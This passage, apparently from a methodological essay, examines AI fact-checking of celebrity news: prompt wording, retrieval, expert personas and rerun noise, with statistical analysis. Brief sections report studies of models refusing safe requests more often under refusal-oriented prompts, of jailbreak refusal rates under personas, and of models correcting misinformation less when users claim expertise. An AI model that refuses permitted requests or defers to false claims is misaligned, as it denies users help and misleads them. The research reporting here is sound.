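| Shift towards a summary padded with repetition | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards a summary reworded to sound more confident | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

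The test with confident wording is the most relevant to gossip because it changed the tone but kept the facts the same. Naming the criteria in the prompt made the models more sensitive to tone than asking directly for a verdict did. As printed, the prompt that names the criteria puts the verdict at the start of the reply, as P2 does. Settling the quoted evidence before the verdict nearly removed the effect of tone.

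Proof-Before-Preference may look more robust than it is, because a model that often answers "tie" has fewer verdicts to change. But ties can't fully explain the result. When the prompt named the criteria, the models also called most equivalent pairs a tie, yet they still changed most of their verdicts after seeing the true labels.

The bigger limitation is that these tests measured consistency rather than accuracy, and a news checker that ignores tone completely could still reject too many true reports. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals. Their models could quote from a source document, whereas Lai's models had only the article itself. The procedure would be easy to adapt. The model would quote each claim, note any specific reason to doubt it, and then reach a verdict from those notes alone. Nobody seems to have tried this on celebrity news.

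### Memory or retrieved evidence

Even a perfect list of claims doesn't tell a model which ones are true. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) measured how well five open models judged claims, first from memory and then with the correct evidence. The models had to answer "supports" or "refutes". The table shows the results on FEVEROUS, a collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia.

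| Model | True claims rejected, from memory | False claims rejected, from memory | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 67% | 62% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 79% | 61% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 77% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66% | 91% | 62% | 82% |

The models were about equally accurate from memory, but some were much more suspicious than others. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest, rejected two thirds of the true claims. It distinguished true claims from false ones better than the smaller Llama model did (d' of 0.93 versus 0.57), but its threshold for rejecting claims was so low (c = −0.88) that it was no more accurate overall.

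Bernardelle and colleagues don't report errors on true claims separately for models given evidence, but the overall accuracy figures put an upper limit on them. About half of the claims were true. With evidence, Llama-3.1-70B got 18% of all claims wrong, so it rejected at most about 36% of the true ones, even if all its errors were on true claims. Evidence therefore cut its rejections of true claims by at least 30 percentage points. The same calculation shows a reduction for the three Qwen models but is inconclusive for Llama-3.1-8B. On the harder HOVER collection, evidence raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy only from 58% to 63%, too little to show whether it rejected fewer true claims.

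These models received exactly the right evidence, which a real search may not find. Accuracy also tended to fall when the evidence was in the middle of a long, unrelated text.

A model working from memory may decline to judge a claim instead of rejecting it, if given the option. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B judge 500 real-world claims. Working from memory, it answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 47% of them. With retrieved evidence, a system built on the same model gave that answer for 2.4%, while "Refuted" verdicts rose from 133 to 334 and "Supported" verdicts from 99 to 142. The paper doesn't break these figures down by whether the claims were true, so the extra refutations could be correct, unwarranted suspicion or a mix of both.

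A model's suspicion can also affect the search for evidence. In Bakke and Heggelund's system, the model first writes an imaginary fact-checking article, and the system then looks for documents that resemble it. The model sometimes refused to write a supporting article for a claim it judged false. Asking for supporting or refuting articles changed about half of the documents retrieved, but the final verdicts stayed fairly stable.

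Comparing memory with retrieval on celebrity news would take only two prompts. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) has a suitable pair. One asks for a verdict from internal knowledge alone, and the other adds evidence. Both allow only "support" or "refute", so a test on gossip should add a third answer. In the Lind story, a search could find the court filing but would probably find nothing about the friend's remark. If the checker treats "nothing found" as "not supported" and every claim must pass, it will reject an accurate report because of that one remark.

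## Does giving the model an expert role help?

An expert role could change which knowledge a model uses, so that a model given the role of a cardiologist uses more knowledge about hearts. It could also change how much support, and what kind, a claim needs for the model to accept it. Or it could change only the tone of the answer and leave the verdict the same.

An expert role can set a standard of evidence for the model. A court reporter wants to see the divorce filing, while a celebrity reporter may accept confirmation from a named publicist, and training data includes plenty of text about both jobs. A role can't supply facts that the training left out, so it could at most help the model find facts it already has.

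A role given to the model ("You are a doctor") also differs from expertise that the user claims ("I am a doctor"). The role is an instruction about how to act, while the user's claim describes the person the model is answering and may discourage it from disagreeing.

### Factual knowledge

In an early large test, none of the roles significantly improved accuracy, and some reduced it. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, gave four families of open models 2,410 factual questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They asked the questions with no role and with each of 162 roles, from "lawyer" and "software engineer" to "mother". Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than other roles, but not better than having no role.

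If roles worked systematically, software should be able to choose a good one for each question. Zheng and colleagues found that choosing the best role after seeing the results raised accuracy considerably, but methods that had to choose in advance often did no better than picking one at random. Noise would produce the same pattern, because when 162 roles are tried on a multiple-choice question, at least one will usually give the right answer by chance.

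Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 roles on six models. Eight were experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and the humanities, and four described a way of behaving, such as "critic" or "safety monitor". Each role was described at three lengths, from a bare label like "You are a mathematician" to about 150 tokens on the expert's background and habits.

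Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. These figures seem to describe a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, because they fit its results elsewhere in the paper. The losses varied widely among the five models with full results:

| Model | No persona | Matched expert | Average of all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
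| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Three models lost between one and three points with the matched expert. The other two lost 22 and 18 points, and at least part of that seems to reflect a problem with the test rather than lost knowledge. Llama's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The persona for those questions was a "helpful assistant", but Llama scored 68.0% on miscellaneous subjects with the same persona. Hu and colleagues scored each model by the answer letter to which it gave the highest probability. A persona that pushed the model towards certain letters could therefore sharply lower its score without affecting its knowledge.

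The matched expert did about as well as the average persona, so the named expertise seems to have made little difference. The matching was loose, though, because the "helpful assistant" stood in for an expert in two of the four subject areas. In an update with newer models, Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 162 roles significantly affected Qwen2.5-7B. The two studies differ on how much roles harm knowledge, but neither found a gain.

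Personas improved some longer answers. On a conversation test that another model scored out of 10, they raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science by 0.60, but lowered coding scores by 0.65. Each category had only ten questions, so these figures are rough. In one failure, Mistral-7B was asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with a mathematician persona it counted nine rolls that total less than 3, when there is only one.

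The effect of a persona also depended on the model's training and the persona's position in the prompt. Hu and colleagues found that the models most strongly trained to follow system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, lost more accuracy on knowledge tasks when given a persona and refused more harmful requests. For Llama, a persona helped more and hurt less in the system prompt than in the user's message. For Qwen and the larger Mixtral model, the position made little difference. The two R1 models, which were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, improved at reasoning, coding and science under any persona, relevant or not, so the extra text seems to have helped them more than the expertise did.

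These models are all small by current standards, so the size of the losses may not carry over to DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5.2. But in Lai's task, as in MMLU, the model has no search and must rely partly on memory, and nothing in these results suggests that an expert role would improve its recall.

### Sounding like an expert

A role can make answers look more expert without making them more accurate. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question four times: with no role, with a generic expert role, and with roles that two automatic methods chose from a list of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

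| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| Generic expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Role chosen by text similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 |
| Role chosen by similarity, then by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

Every role made answers seem deeper but less clear, and none improved accuracy. Answers in the two automatic conditions were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms. These changes helped slightly when people wanted advice, for instance about chest pain, and the best role raised the overall average for such questions from 4.38 to 4.40. The changes hurt when people wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation, and the same method lowered the average for those questions from 4.44 to 4.32.

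These accuracy scores come from one model grading another's answers, so they are weaker evidence than MMLU results. But an expert tone would be more likely to raise the grades than lower them, and accuracy scores still didn't rise. In a system like Lai's, an expert role might similarly make the reasons sound more authoritative without improving the verdicts.

### Readiness to refuse

Roles have clearer effects on decisions that depend on a threshold. Hu and colleagues found that the longest "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals of attacks designed to get around a model's safety training from 42 to 56 of 79 prompts (53.2% to 70.9%). The label "You are a safety monitor" alone raised them to 49, so some of the increase may come from the role itself, though seven prompts is a small difference.

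All three of their safety tests used only harmful requests, so they couldn't reveal unnecessary refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) also included safe requests and compared eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models. The prompts set priorities, such as refusing harmful requests or answering directly, rather than assigning expert roles.

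Prompts that emphasised refusal lowered the threshold for refusing (c) to 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that emphasised answering. The threshold fell in all 13 models. Sensitivity (d') changed by a smaller amount and less consistently. At a d' of 2.4, which is typical of the study, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

Asking for evidence didn't make the models better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Their d', a measure of this ability, was 2.25 with prompts that told them to answer only when the evidence supported it and 2.46 with prompts that told them to answer directly. More specific instructions also didn't reliably improve this ability, though they made models more likely to refuse. Cost limited testing of the three leading commercial models to 28 to 30 requests each, so most of this evidence comes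 from open models.

A fact-checking role could work the same way, by making a model more or less likely to answer "fake". Lie detection is a closer comparison, because the task is to judge whether someone is telling the truth.

### Judging who is lying

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying or telling the truth. The model's persona was one of several things they varied. Personas such as an FBI agent and an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to how often the model judged people truthful.

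The model's bias depended heavily on the situation. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a university account of the research, reports that in one study the model caught 85.8% of lies but believed only 19.5% of true statements. It could barely tell the two apart (d' = 0.21) and was strongly biased toward calling statements lies (c = −0.97). When people talked about their friends, the model judged 71.7% of statements truthful and was right 57.7% of the time. If half of those statements were lies, it caught about 36% of lies and doubted 21% of true statements, which is a bias toward believing people (c ≈ +0.59).

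Suspicion made the model less accurate when most people were honest. In one set of interviews, its accuracy fell to 15.9% with a realistic share of liars. Human judges are right more than 70% of the time on the same interviews.

The FBI result counts against the idea that roles change the standard of proof, because an FBI agent's role should make a model more suspicious if any role does. Earlier research, which Markowitz and Levine also cite, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard judged almost everything they read to be true even when the prompt was meant to arouse suspicion. Suggesting suspicion may not be enough to make a model more skeptical.

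A stated rule had a much larger effect. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four newer and older models the core principles of one of seven theories of deception and asked them to judge 700 written statements. Two of the theories lead to almost opposite rules:

- The verifiability approach holds that honest people offer details that others could check, while liars prefer details that nobody can check.
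- Truth-default theory holds that people are honest most of the time and that listeners normally believe them.

Models following the verifiability approach judged only 32.2% of statements truthful, compared with 88.1% for models following truth-default theory. Average accuracy varied much less across the seven theories, from 50.9% to 58.8%. If truths and lies were equally common, as the researchers intended, these figures imply that models called between 59% and 67% of true statements lies when using the verifiability approach, and between 3% and 11% when using truth-default theory.

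The principles themselves seem to have caused most of this difference. In half of the trials, the models also received passages from research on the theory, but the passages lowered the average share of statements judged truthful only from 59.7% to 57.0% and had no significant effect on accuracy.

The average effect on accuracy was small, but accuracy changed a great deal on some material. On interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game, it ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. A rule can therefore affect more than the threshold when it fits a particular kind of text well or badly.

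The verifiability approach also resembles the reasoning behind many of DeepSeek's and GPT-5.2's wrong rejections of stories about private life. Such a rule can make a model disbelieve most true statements. Replacing it could plausibly remove many of these errors, even if the replacement gives the model no new facts.

### Roles with an identity

Roles can also make judgment worse, especially when they come with political loyalties. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models eight personas with different political and demographic attributes, then had them judge true and false headlines and interpret numerical evidence from scientific studies.

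The personas reduced the models' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by up to 9%. That is the worst result from 64 combinations of model and persona, so chance probably explains part of it. In the science task, models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer agreed with their assigned politics. Prompts designed to remove the bias mostly failed.

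The role of entertainment specialist has no obvious political bias, but it could give a model a professional bias towards celebrity journalism, leading it to accept false stories along with true ones. Lai found no detectable loss of recall with P4, which counts against a strong effect of this kind.

### When the user claims the expertise

Users often mention their job or education when they ask a question, and this shouldn't affect the facts in the answer. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using questions with fixed answers, such as where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine. Some prompts described the user as a medical historian, and others as a school pupil preparing a science project or a casual Wikipedia reader who believes everything. The study found that such descriptions could make models' answers less reliable.

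A user's claim to be an expert can also make models less likely to correct a mistake. In *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models*, Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues (2025) wrote 320 prompts on ten subjects that attract misinformation and collected 2,560 responses from four leading models. The prompts varied in the user's role, purpose and apparent open-mindedness, and in their complexity. Corrections were less likely and less effective when the user claimed to be an expert, wanted help with creative work or framed the request in a closed-minded way.

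Models also differed considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 74% lower odds of giving a strong correction than Claude Sonnet 4.5. For example, if Claude strongly corrected 80% of cases, Gemini would strongly correct about 51%.

Some of this leniency toward false claims may be reasonable. A novelist who wants a character to believe a myth doesn't need the model to refute it, and an expert probably needs less explanation, though experts can be wrong too. The study measured only how models handled misinformation, so it can't show whether they also became less suspicious of accurate claims.

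It therefore matters whether a prompt gives the expert role to the model or to the person addressing it. P4 tells the model that it is an entertainment fact-checker. If a platform instead passed along a message saying "I am an entertainment fact-checker, and this story is true", the model might accept the story out of deference. Both prompts could reduce false positives, but anyone spreading fake stories could write the second. Zheng and colleagues found that telling a model whom it was talking to worked only slightly better than telling it who it was, but their exam questions contained no opinion for the model to defer to.

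### How P4 might have worked

P4 cast DeepSeek as an entertainment fact-checker and told it to judge only the article's specific claims. With this prompt, DeepSeek corrected about half of its repeated errors. The evidence so far makes it unlikely that P4 gave DeepSeek access to more knowledge, but it may have changed the standard of proof DeepSeek applied.

This is a hypothesis, and it has two versions. In the first, P4 only lowers the amount of support DeepSeek requires, so DeepSeek should also have missed more fakes. In the second, P4 changes the kind of support that counts. DeepSeek might check for what an entertainment reporter would expect, such as a named representative, a dated social media post or a specific event, instead of an official record.

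An invented example shows why the versions differ. Suppose 30% of true celebrity stories and 15% of false ones cite an official record, while 65% of true stories and 15% of false ones name a source who could confirm them.

| Rule | True stories rejected | False stories rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Require an official record | 70% | 85% |
| Use the same evidence with a more lenient threshold | 35% | about 55% |
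| Require a named source instead | 35% | 85% |

Both changes halve the wrong rejections, but only the new kind of proof does so without making the model accept more fakes. It raises d' from 0.51 to 1.42 without giving the model any new facts about the stories, because the model now uses a more informative part of the text.

Lai's results fit the second version better, because DeepSeek's recall did not fall with P4. Research on other tasks supports it less. The theories of deception and the safety prompts changed models' thresholds much more than their ability to discriminate, and the FBI persona didn't even change the threshold. P4 also contains no standard of proof for an entertainment fact-checker, so DeepSeek would have had to infer one from the role.

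The claim instruction, rather than the expert role, could have produced this effect. "Judge only the specific claims" is a rule about what counts, and the lie-detection studies suggest that rules affect models more than job titles do. But those studies used different models from one another, so the contrast between the FBI agent and the theories is only weak evidence.

A few control prompts would separate these explanations. Each should keep P4's question, reply format and order of answer options. Laubrock found that changing the order moved the threshold by an average of 0.78, about three times the difference between the refusal and answering prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study.

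| Control prompt | Expected result if P4 changes the kind of proof | Result that would favour another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-news fact-checker, with the claim instruction | Corrects fewer real gossip articles than P4 | Works as well as P4, so any fact-checker will do |
| Sceptical entertainment fact-checker, with the claim instruction | Keeps much of P4's ability to tell real gossip from fake | Rejects more of both, with no better d' than the baseline, so the role only sets a threshold |
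| Entertainment fact-checker, without the claim instruction | Keeps much of P4's benefit, if the role conveys the standard | Loses most of it, so the claim instruction matters more |
| No role, but a list of what counts as support for celebrity news | Works at least as well as P4 | Does little, so the standard is not the explanation |

The hard-news expert is the most useful comparison because it keeps the prestige of expertise and changes only the field. If it did worse on gossip but better on politics, the field would clearly matter. The sceptical expert needs careful wording because "You are sceptical" encourages more rejections, so the test should compare d' as well as false-positive rates.

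The last control omits the role and states the standard of evidence directly. The prompt might say that a statement from a named representative, a post on the person's own account or a court filing can each support a report, and that excited writing is not evidence for or against the report. If this worked, developers could state the standard openly and adjust it for each genre, rather than rely on whatever a job title suggests to a particular model.

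The fake gossip in these tests should include some stories that imitate good entertainment reporting, with invented publicists and exact dates. If P4 makes DeepSeek rely on such details, DeepSeek should miss more of these fakes than under the baseline, even if it catches as many stories attributed to anonymous "insiders". Average recall might not show this weakness.

Researchers could test the knowledge explanation more simply by asking DeepSeek several hundred factual questions about celebrities' marriages, films and court cases, with and without the entertainment role. If the role didn't improve accuracy, better recall would be an unlikely reason for P4's success. If it did, celebrity news would be an exception to what Zheng and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found with exam questions.

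## How much of a measured improvement is due to the prompt?

Some of the corrections attributed to P4 would have happened without it. When Lai reran the baseline prompt on the same 249 rejected articles, DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 94 (37.8%), even though the temperature was set to zero.

Changes like these, which occur even when the prompt and text stay the same, are rerun instability. They affect any comparison of two prompts, because testing the second prompt also means running the model again.

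### Why the same prompt gives different verdicts

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. The same text can still produce different answers because the probabilities shift slightly between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0, but subtracting first leaves 0.1.

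The order changes mainly because the server's load varies. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and common software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A verdict can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that added in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

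That software took 42 seconds instead of 26 for a test on a smaller model. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the programs that run models for users have begun to adopt the software.

Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model chooses between "know" and "have". Their probabilities were 49.75% and 43.91% on one hardware set-up but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, so the model's choice changed from "know" to "have". *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation hardly affects probabilities near 0 or 1 but is significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A rerun may therefore change a borderline verdict but should not change one that the model gives with near certainty.

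One changed token can alter all the text after it, which makes long reasoning especially unstable. Yuan and colleagues found that a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of nine percentage points across 12 hardware set-ups. For two models that didn't reason at length, the standard deviation was about two points. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all of the variation.

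Random sampling may be another cause of DeepSeek's 37.8%. If Lai used the model's thinking mode, the service probably ignored the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is.

### Why errors seem to correct themselves

Suppose a model judges 500 real articles. It always rejects 100 of them and rejects each of the other 400 one time in five. On the first run, it rejects about 180 articles, including about 80 of the 400. If a researcher reruns only those 180 with the same prompt, the model rejects the 100 again but only about 16 of the 80, so the number of errors falls by about 64, or 36%.

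The model hasn't improved. If the researcher had rerun all 500 articles, about 64 of the 320 that the model first accepted would have become new errors, and the total number of errors would still be 180. The apparent improvement arises only because the researcher selected articles the model had just done badly on, and some of those results were bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

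*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found the same pattern when comparing language models question by question. Accuracy mostly rose on questions where it was initially low and mostly fell where it was initially high. Regression to the mean didn't explain all of the changes, because the subjects in which accuracy fell differed between model families.

Similar totals can hide changed verdicts on individual items. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that the model Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed items on the first run and eight on a retest, but changed its verdict on seven of the 18. The model accepted all 18 matching valid items both times.

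A model can even seem to have learned something when it hasn't been trained between tests. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same model twice on 200 mathematics problems. It solved six problems only the second time and nine only the first time. In another test, 16 results changed when the server handled 64 requests at once, but only four changed when it handled them one at a time. On 1,163 problems chosen to be near the limit of the model's ability, 18.9% of the results changed.

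If DeepSeek's overall false-positive rate had stayed at 17.5%, a full rerun of Lai's first experiment would have turned about 94 of the 1,172 accepted gossip articles into rejections. About as many rejections would have become acceptances, so about 13% of its verdicts on real gossip would have changed.

### What would a third baseline run have done?

Lai removed the most obvious part of this problem by counting corrections only among the 155 articles that DeepSeek rejected twice. But two rejections don't show that the model would reject an article consistently. A model that rejects an article half the time has a one in four chance of rejecting it twice in a row, and then an even chance of accepting it on the third run.

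P4 should be compared with a third run of the baseline prompt, which Lai didn't carry out. The estimates below use Lai's counts but are not Lai's. They assume that an article's chance of rejection is the same every time it is submitted with the baseline prompt.

Under that assumption, a third run should accept at most about 38% of the 155 articles. Each run tends to remove the articles that the model accepts most readily, so the acceptance rate should stay at 37.8% or fall.

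A more realistic estimate needs an assumption about how the chances of rejection vary between articles. The beta distribution is a common choice because it describes proportions between 0 and 1 and can put many articles near each end. It has two parameters, a and b, which Lai's two rejection rates determine:

first run: a ÷ (a + b) = 17.5%

second run, for articles already rejected once: (a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 1) = 62.2%

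These give a = 0.148 and b = 0.696. The share of twice-rejected articles that a third run would accept is then:

b ÷ (a + b + 2) = 24.5%

That is about 38 of the 155 articles. P4 corrected 77, so roughly half of its corrections may be noise. The table compares this estimate with the two most extreme patterns that fit the same rejection rates.

| How often the baseline prompt rejects real gossip | Accepted on a third baseline run, out of 155 | P4's additional corrections |
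|---|---|---|
| 400 articles 62% of the time, the rest never | 59 (38%) | 18 |
| Beta distribution | 38 (24.5%) | 39 |
| 147 articles always, the rest 8% of the time | 8 (5%) | 69 |

P4 did better than all three. Even the lower limit of the interval for its correction rate, 41.9%, is above 37.8%, although the 37.8% is itself an estimate with an interval of 32.0% to 43.9%. Allowing for the uncertainty in both figures, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time even in the first row. P4 therefore probably did correct some errors, but its effect on these articles could be anywhere from about 12 to 45 percentage points.

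These are Wilson intervals, which Lai also used. For an observed proportion p among n articles, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The simpler textbook interval fails near 0% and 100%. P2 corrected none of GPT-5.2's 33 errors, so that method would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 33 articles are enough to prove the prompt never works. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 10.4%. Neither method corrects for regression to the mean, so P4's interval describes the raw correction rate, including any corrections the baseline prompt would also have made.

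### If the model changed between runs

The calculation could be wrong if DeepSeek's behaviour drifted. Commercial services can vary even when the named version stays the same. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. The average score showed no long-term trend but rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, with a swing of about 14 points on a 100-point scale. They suggest that providers may use methods that need less computation when their servers are busy, though they couldn't observe this directly.

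If DeepSeek changed between Lai's first experiment and the later test, the beta estimate is unreliable because it combines one rate from each. In the extreme case, a lasting change to the service caused all 94 new acceptances. A third baseline run would then have accepted none of the 155, and all 77 of P4's corrections would be genuine. The 38% ceiling would still hold, because it assumes only that the model behaved consistently during the later test.

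Drift during that test would be a bigger problem. If the model became more lenient after the baseline run, the change would look like an effect of P4. Lai used a single session, which makes this less likely, and alternating the prompts from one article to the next would reduce the risk further.

### The missing reversals

Both prompts ran on all 249 articles, and the baseline prompt accepted 94 of them on its second run. The number of those 94 that P4 labeled fake is unpublished, but it would make most of these assumptions unnecessary. If P4 were no better than the baseline, noise would change about as many of the 94 from real to fake as it changed from fake to real among the other 155, so this number would show how many corrections to expect from noise alone.

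McNemar's test, the standard test for paired verdicts, uses that fact. It ignores articles that received the same verdict under both prompts and counts the changes in each direction. If the prompts are equally likely to reject real articles, each change is like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test gives the probability that this many tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed changes.

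With 77 corrections, P4 would be significantly better than the baseline at the 5% level if it had at most about 53 reversals. The beta distribution predicts about 38 reversals from noise alone.

Lai reports a paired exact test with p < 0.001 but doesn't say how many reversals it included. If the test covered all 249 articles, P4 must have had at most about 40 reversals, which would be strong evidence that P4 worked. If the test covered only the 155, every change was a correction by definition, so it would have given a tiny p-value even if P4 had been an exact copy of the baseline prompt.

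### Did the prompts harm GPT-5.2?

Regression to the mean could also explain many of the reversals in GPT-5.2's pilot, if the 44 articles were all past errors.

Fitting a beta distribution to GPT-5.2's rejection rates of 20.9% and 75% gives about five reversals and five corrections from another baseline run. P1, P3 and P4 each produced seven or eight reversals. With so few articles, the exact paired test can't distinguish any of the prompts from the baseline:

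| Prompt | Reversals minus corrections | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| P1, reminder | 6 | 0.11 |
| P2, claim-first | 3 | 0.25 |
| P3, both | 6 | 0.07 |
| P4, expert role | 4 | 0.34 |

P2 changed only three verdicts, all in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, this result would have a two-sided p-value of 0.25. Reaching the 5% level would take at least six changes in one direction.

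The four results all use the same articles and the same baseline run, so they don't independently confirm one another. If GPT-5.2 happened to be lenient in that run, all four prompts would look harmful. Correcting for four tests would raise the smallest p-value from 0.07 to 0.28.

The pilot doesn't show that the prompts are harmless, either. There were only three changes with P2, far fewer than the ten that the beta distribution predicts for a plain rerun. So GPT-5.2 may have been fairly stable within the pilot and changed mainly between the first experiment and the pilot. In that case, noise would explain fewer of the other prompts' reversals, and P1 and P3 may have made the model more suspicious. A second baseline run on the same 44 articles would have helped settle this.

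### Better judgment or more leniency?

If P4 did correct about 39 errors that the baseline prompt would not have, it could have done so by helping DeepSeek tell real gossip from fake, or by making it more likely to call any item real.

Under the baseline prompt, DeepSeek's d' was about 0.97 and its c about 0.45. P4's recall was 53.9%, but its d' and c can't be calculated because its false-positive rate is unknown. Lai never ran P4 on the 1,172 real articles that DeepSeek had originally accepted. P4 rejected 78 of the 155 twice-rejected real articles, so its false-positive rate across all 1,421 real articles is at least 5.5%. The table shows what different totals of false positives would mean.

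| P4's verdicts on the other 1,266 real gossip articles | False-positive rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects none | 5.5% | 1.70 | 0.75 |
| It rejects a third fewer than the baseline would | 11.7% | 1.29 | 0.55 |
| It rejects enough to match the baseline's total | 17.5% | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| It rejects about 195 | 19.2% | 0.97 | 0.39 |

The second row is a reasonable guess. Under the beta distribution, the baseline prompt would have rejected about 117 of the 155 articles on a third run. P4 rejected 78, a third fewer. If P4 cut rejections by a third across all real gossip, the false-positive rate would fall from 17.5% to about 12%, a smaller improvement than the raw correction rate suggests. However, P4 may not affect borderline and consistently rejected articles equally.

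In the last row, P4 is no better than the baseline at telling real articles from fake ones. For that to be true, DeepSeek would have to reject about 195 of the other 1,266 articles, compared with about 132 with the baseline prompt. This seems unlikely, but P4's question about factual accuracy could make DeepSeek reject some articles it previously accepted.

Steady recall is reassuring because a more lenient model should catch fewer fakes. Lai's p-value of 0.289 and the two recall rates imply that DeepSeek changed its verdict on about 57 of the 347 fakes, newly catching 33 and newly missing 24. That 16% is close to the estimated 13% of verdicts on real gossip that would change if the same prompt were rerun, so P4 may have had almost no systematic effect on fakes.

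A real improvement in judgment would be unusual, though. In the safety tests by Gupta and Tanwisuth, the choice of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in threshold that their other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the variation in sensitivity.

A complete analysis would also need a separate threshold for each genre. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* describes a similar problem in people, who tend to favour claims that suit their own side ("myside bias").

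### A test that could tell

Running both prompts several times on all the real and fake articles, not just on past errors, stops regression to the mean from favouring the new prompt, because the articles aren't selected by their earlier verdicts. For each prompt, the articles' average rejection rate is the false-positive rate for real articles and the recall for fakes. d' and c can be calculated from these two rates.

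*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that taking a single output per prompt can make random variation look like an effect of the wording. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites a study of model updates in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, provides a good model for measuring how much a new prompt changes individual verdicts. GPT-4.1 compared two other models' answers to 500 questions under eight sets of instructions, and Yorke repeated every set unchanged. Simply rerunning the default instructions changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of questions, although the overall score moved by only about a point. Yorke then calculated:

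excess change = change between two prompts − average change when each prompt is rerun

Instructions that put accuracy first gave a different outcome from the default on 26.9% of questions, but 19.3% of outcomes changed when the same instructions were rerun. The excess over rerun noise was 6.7 percentage points, and about three quarters of the apparent effect was noise. Both prompts in a comparison need their own reruns because some prompts give more stable outcomes than others. When instructions asked for a verdict without reasoning, between 2% and 7% of outcomes changed on a rerun.

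Excess change shows that a prompt affects verdicts, but judging whether it improves them still requires the false-positive rate and recall. In Yorke's experiment, the accuracy-first instructions changed many outcomes but had little effect on the overall score.

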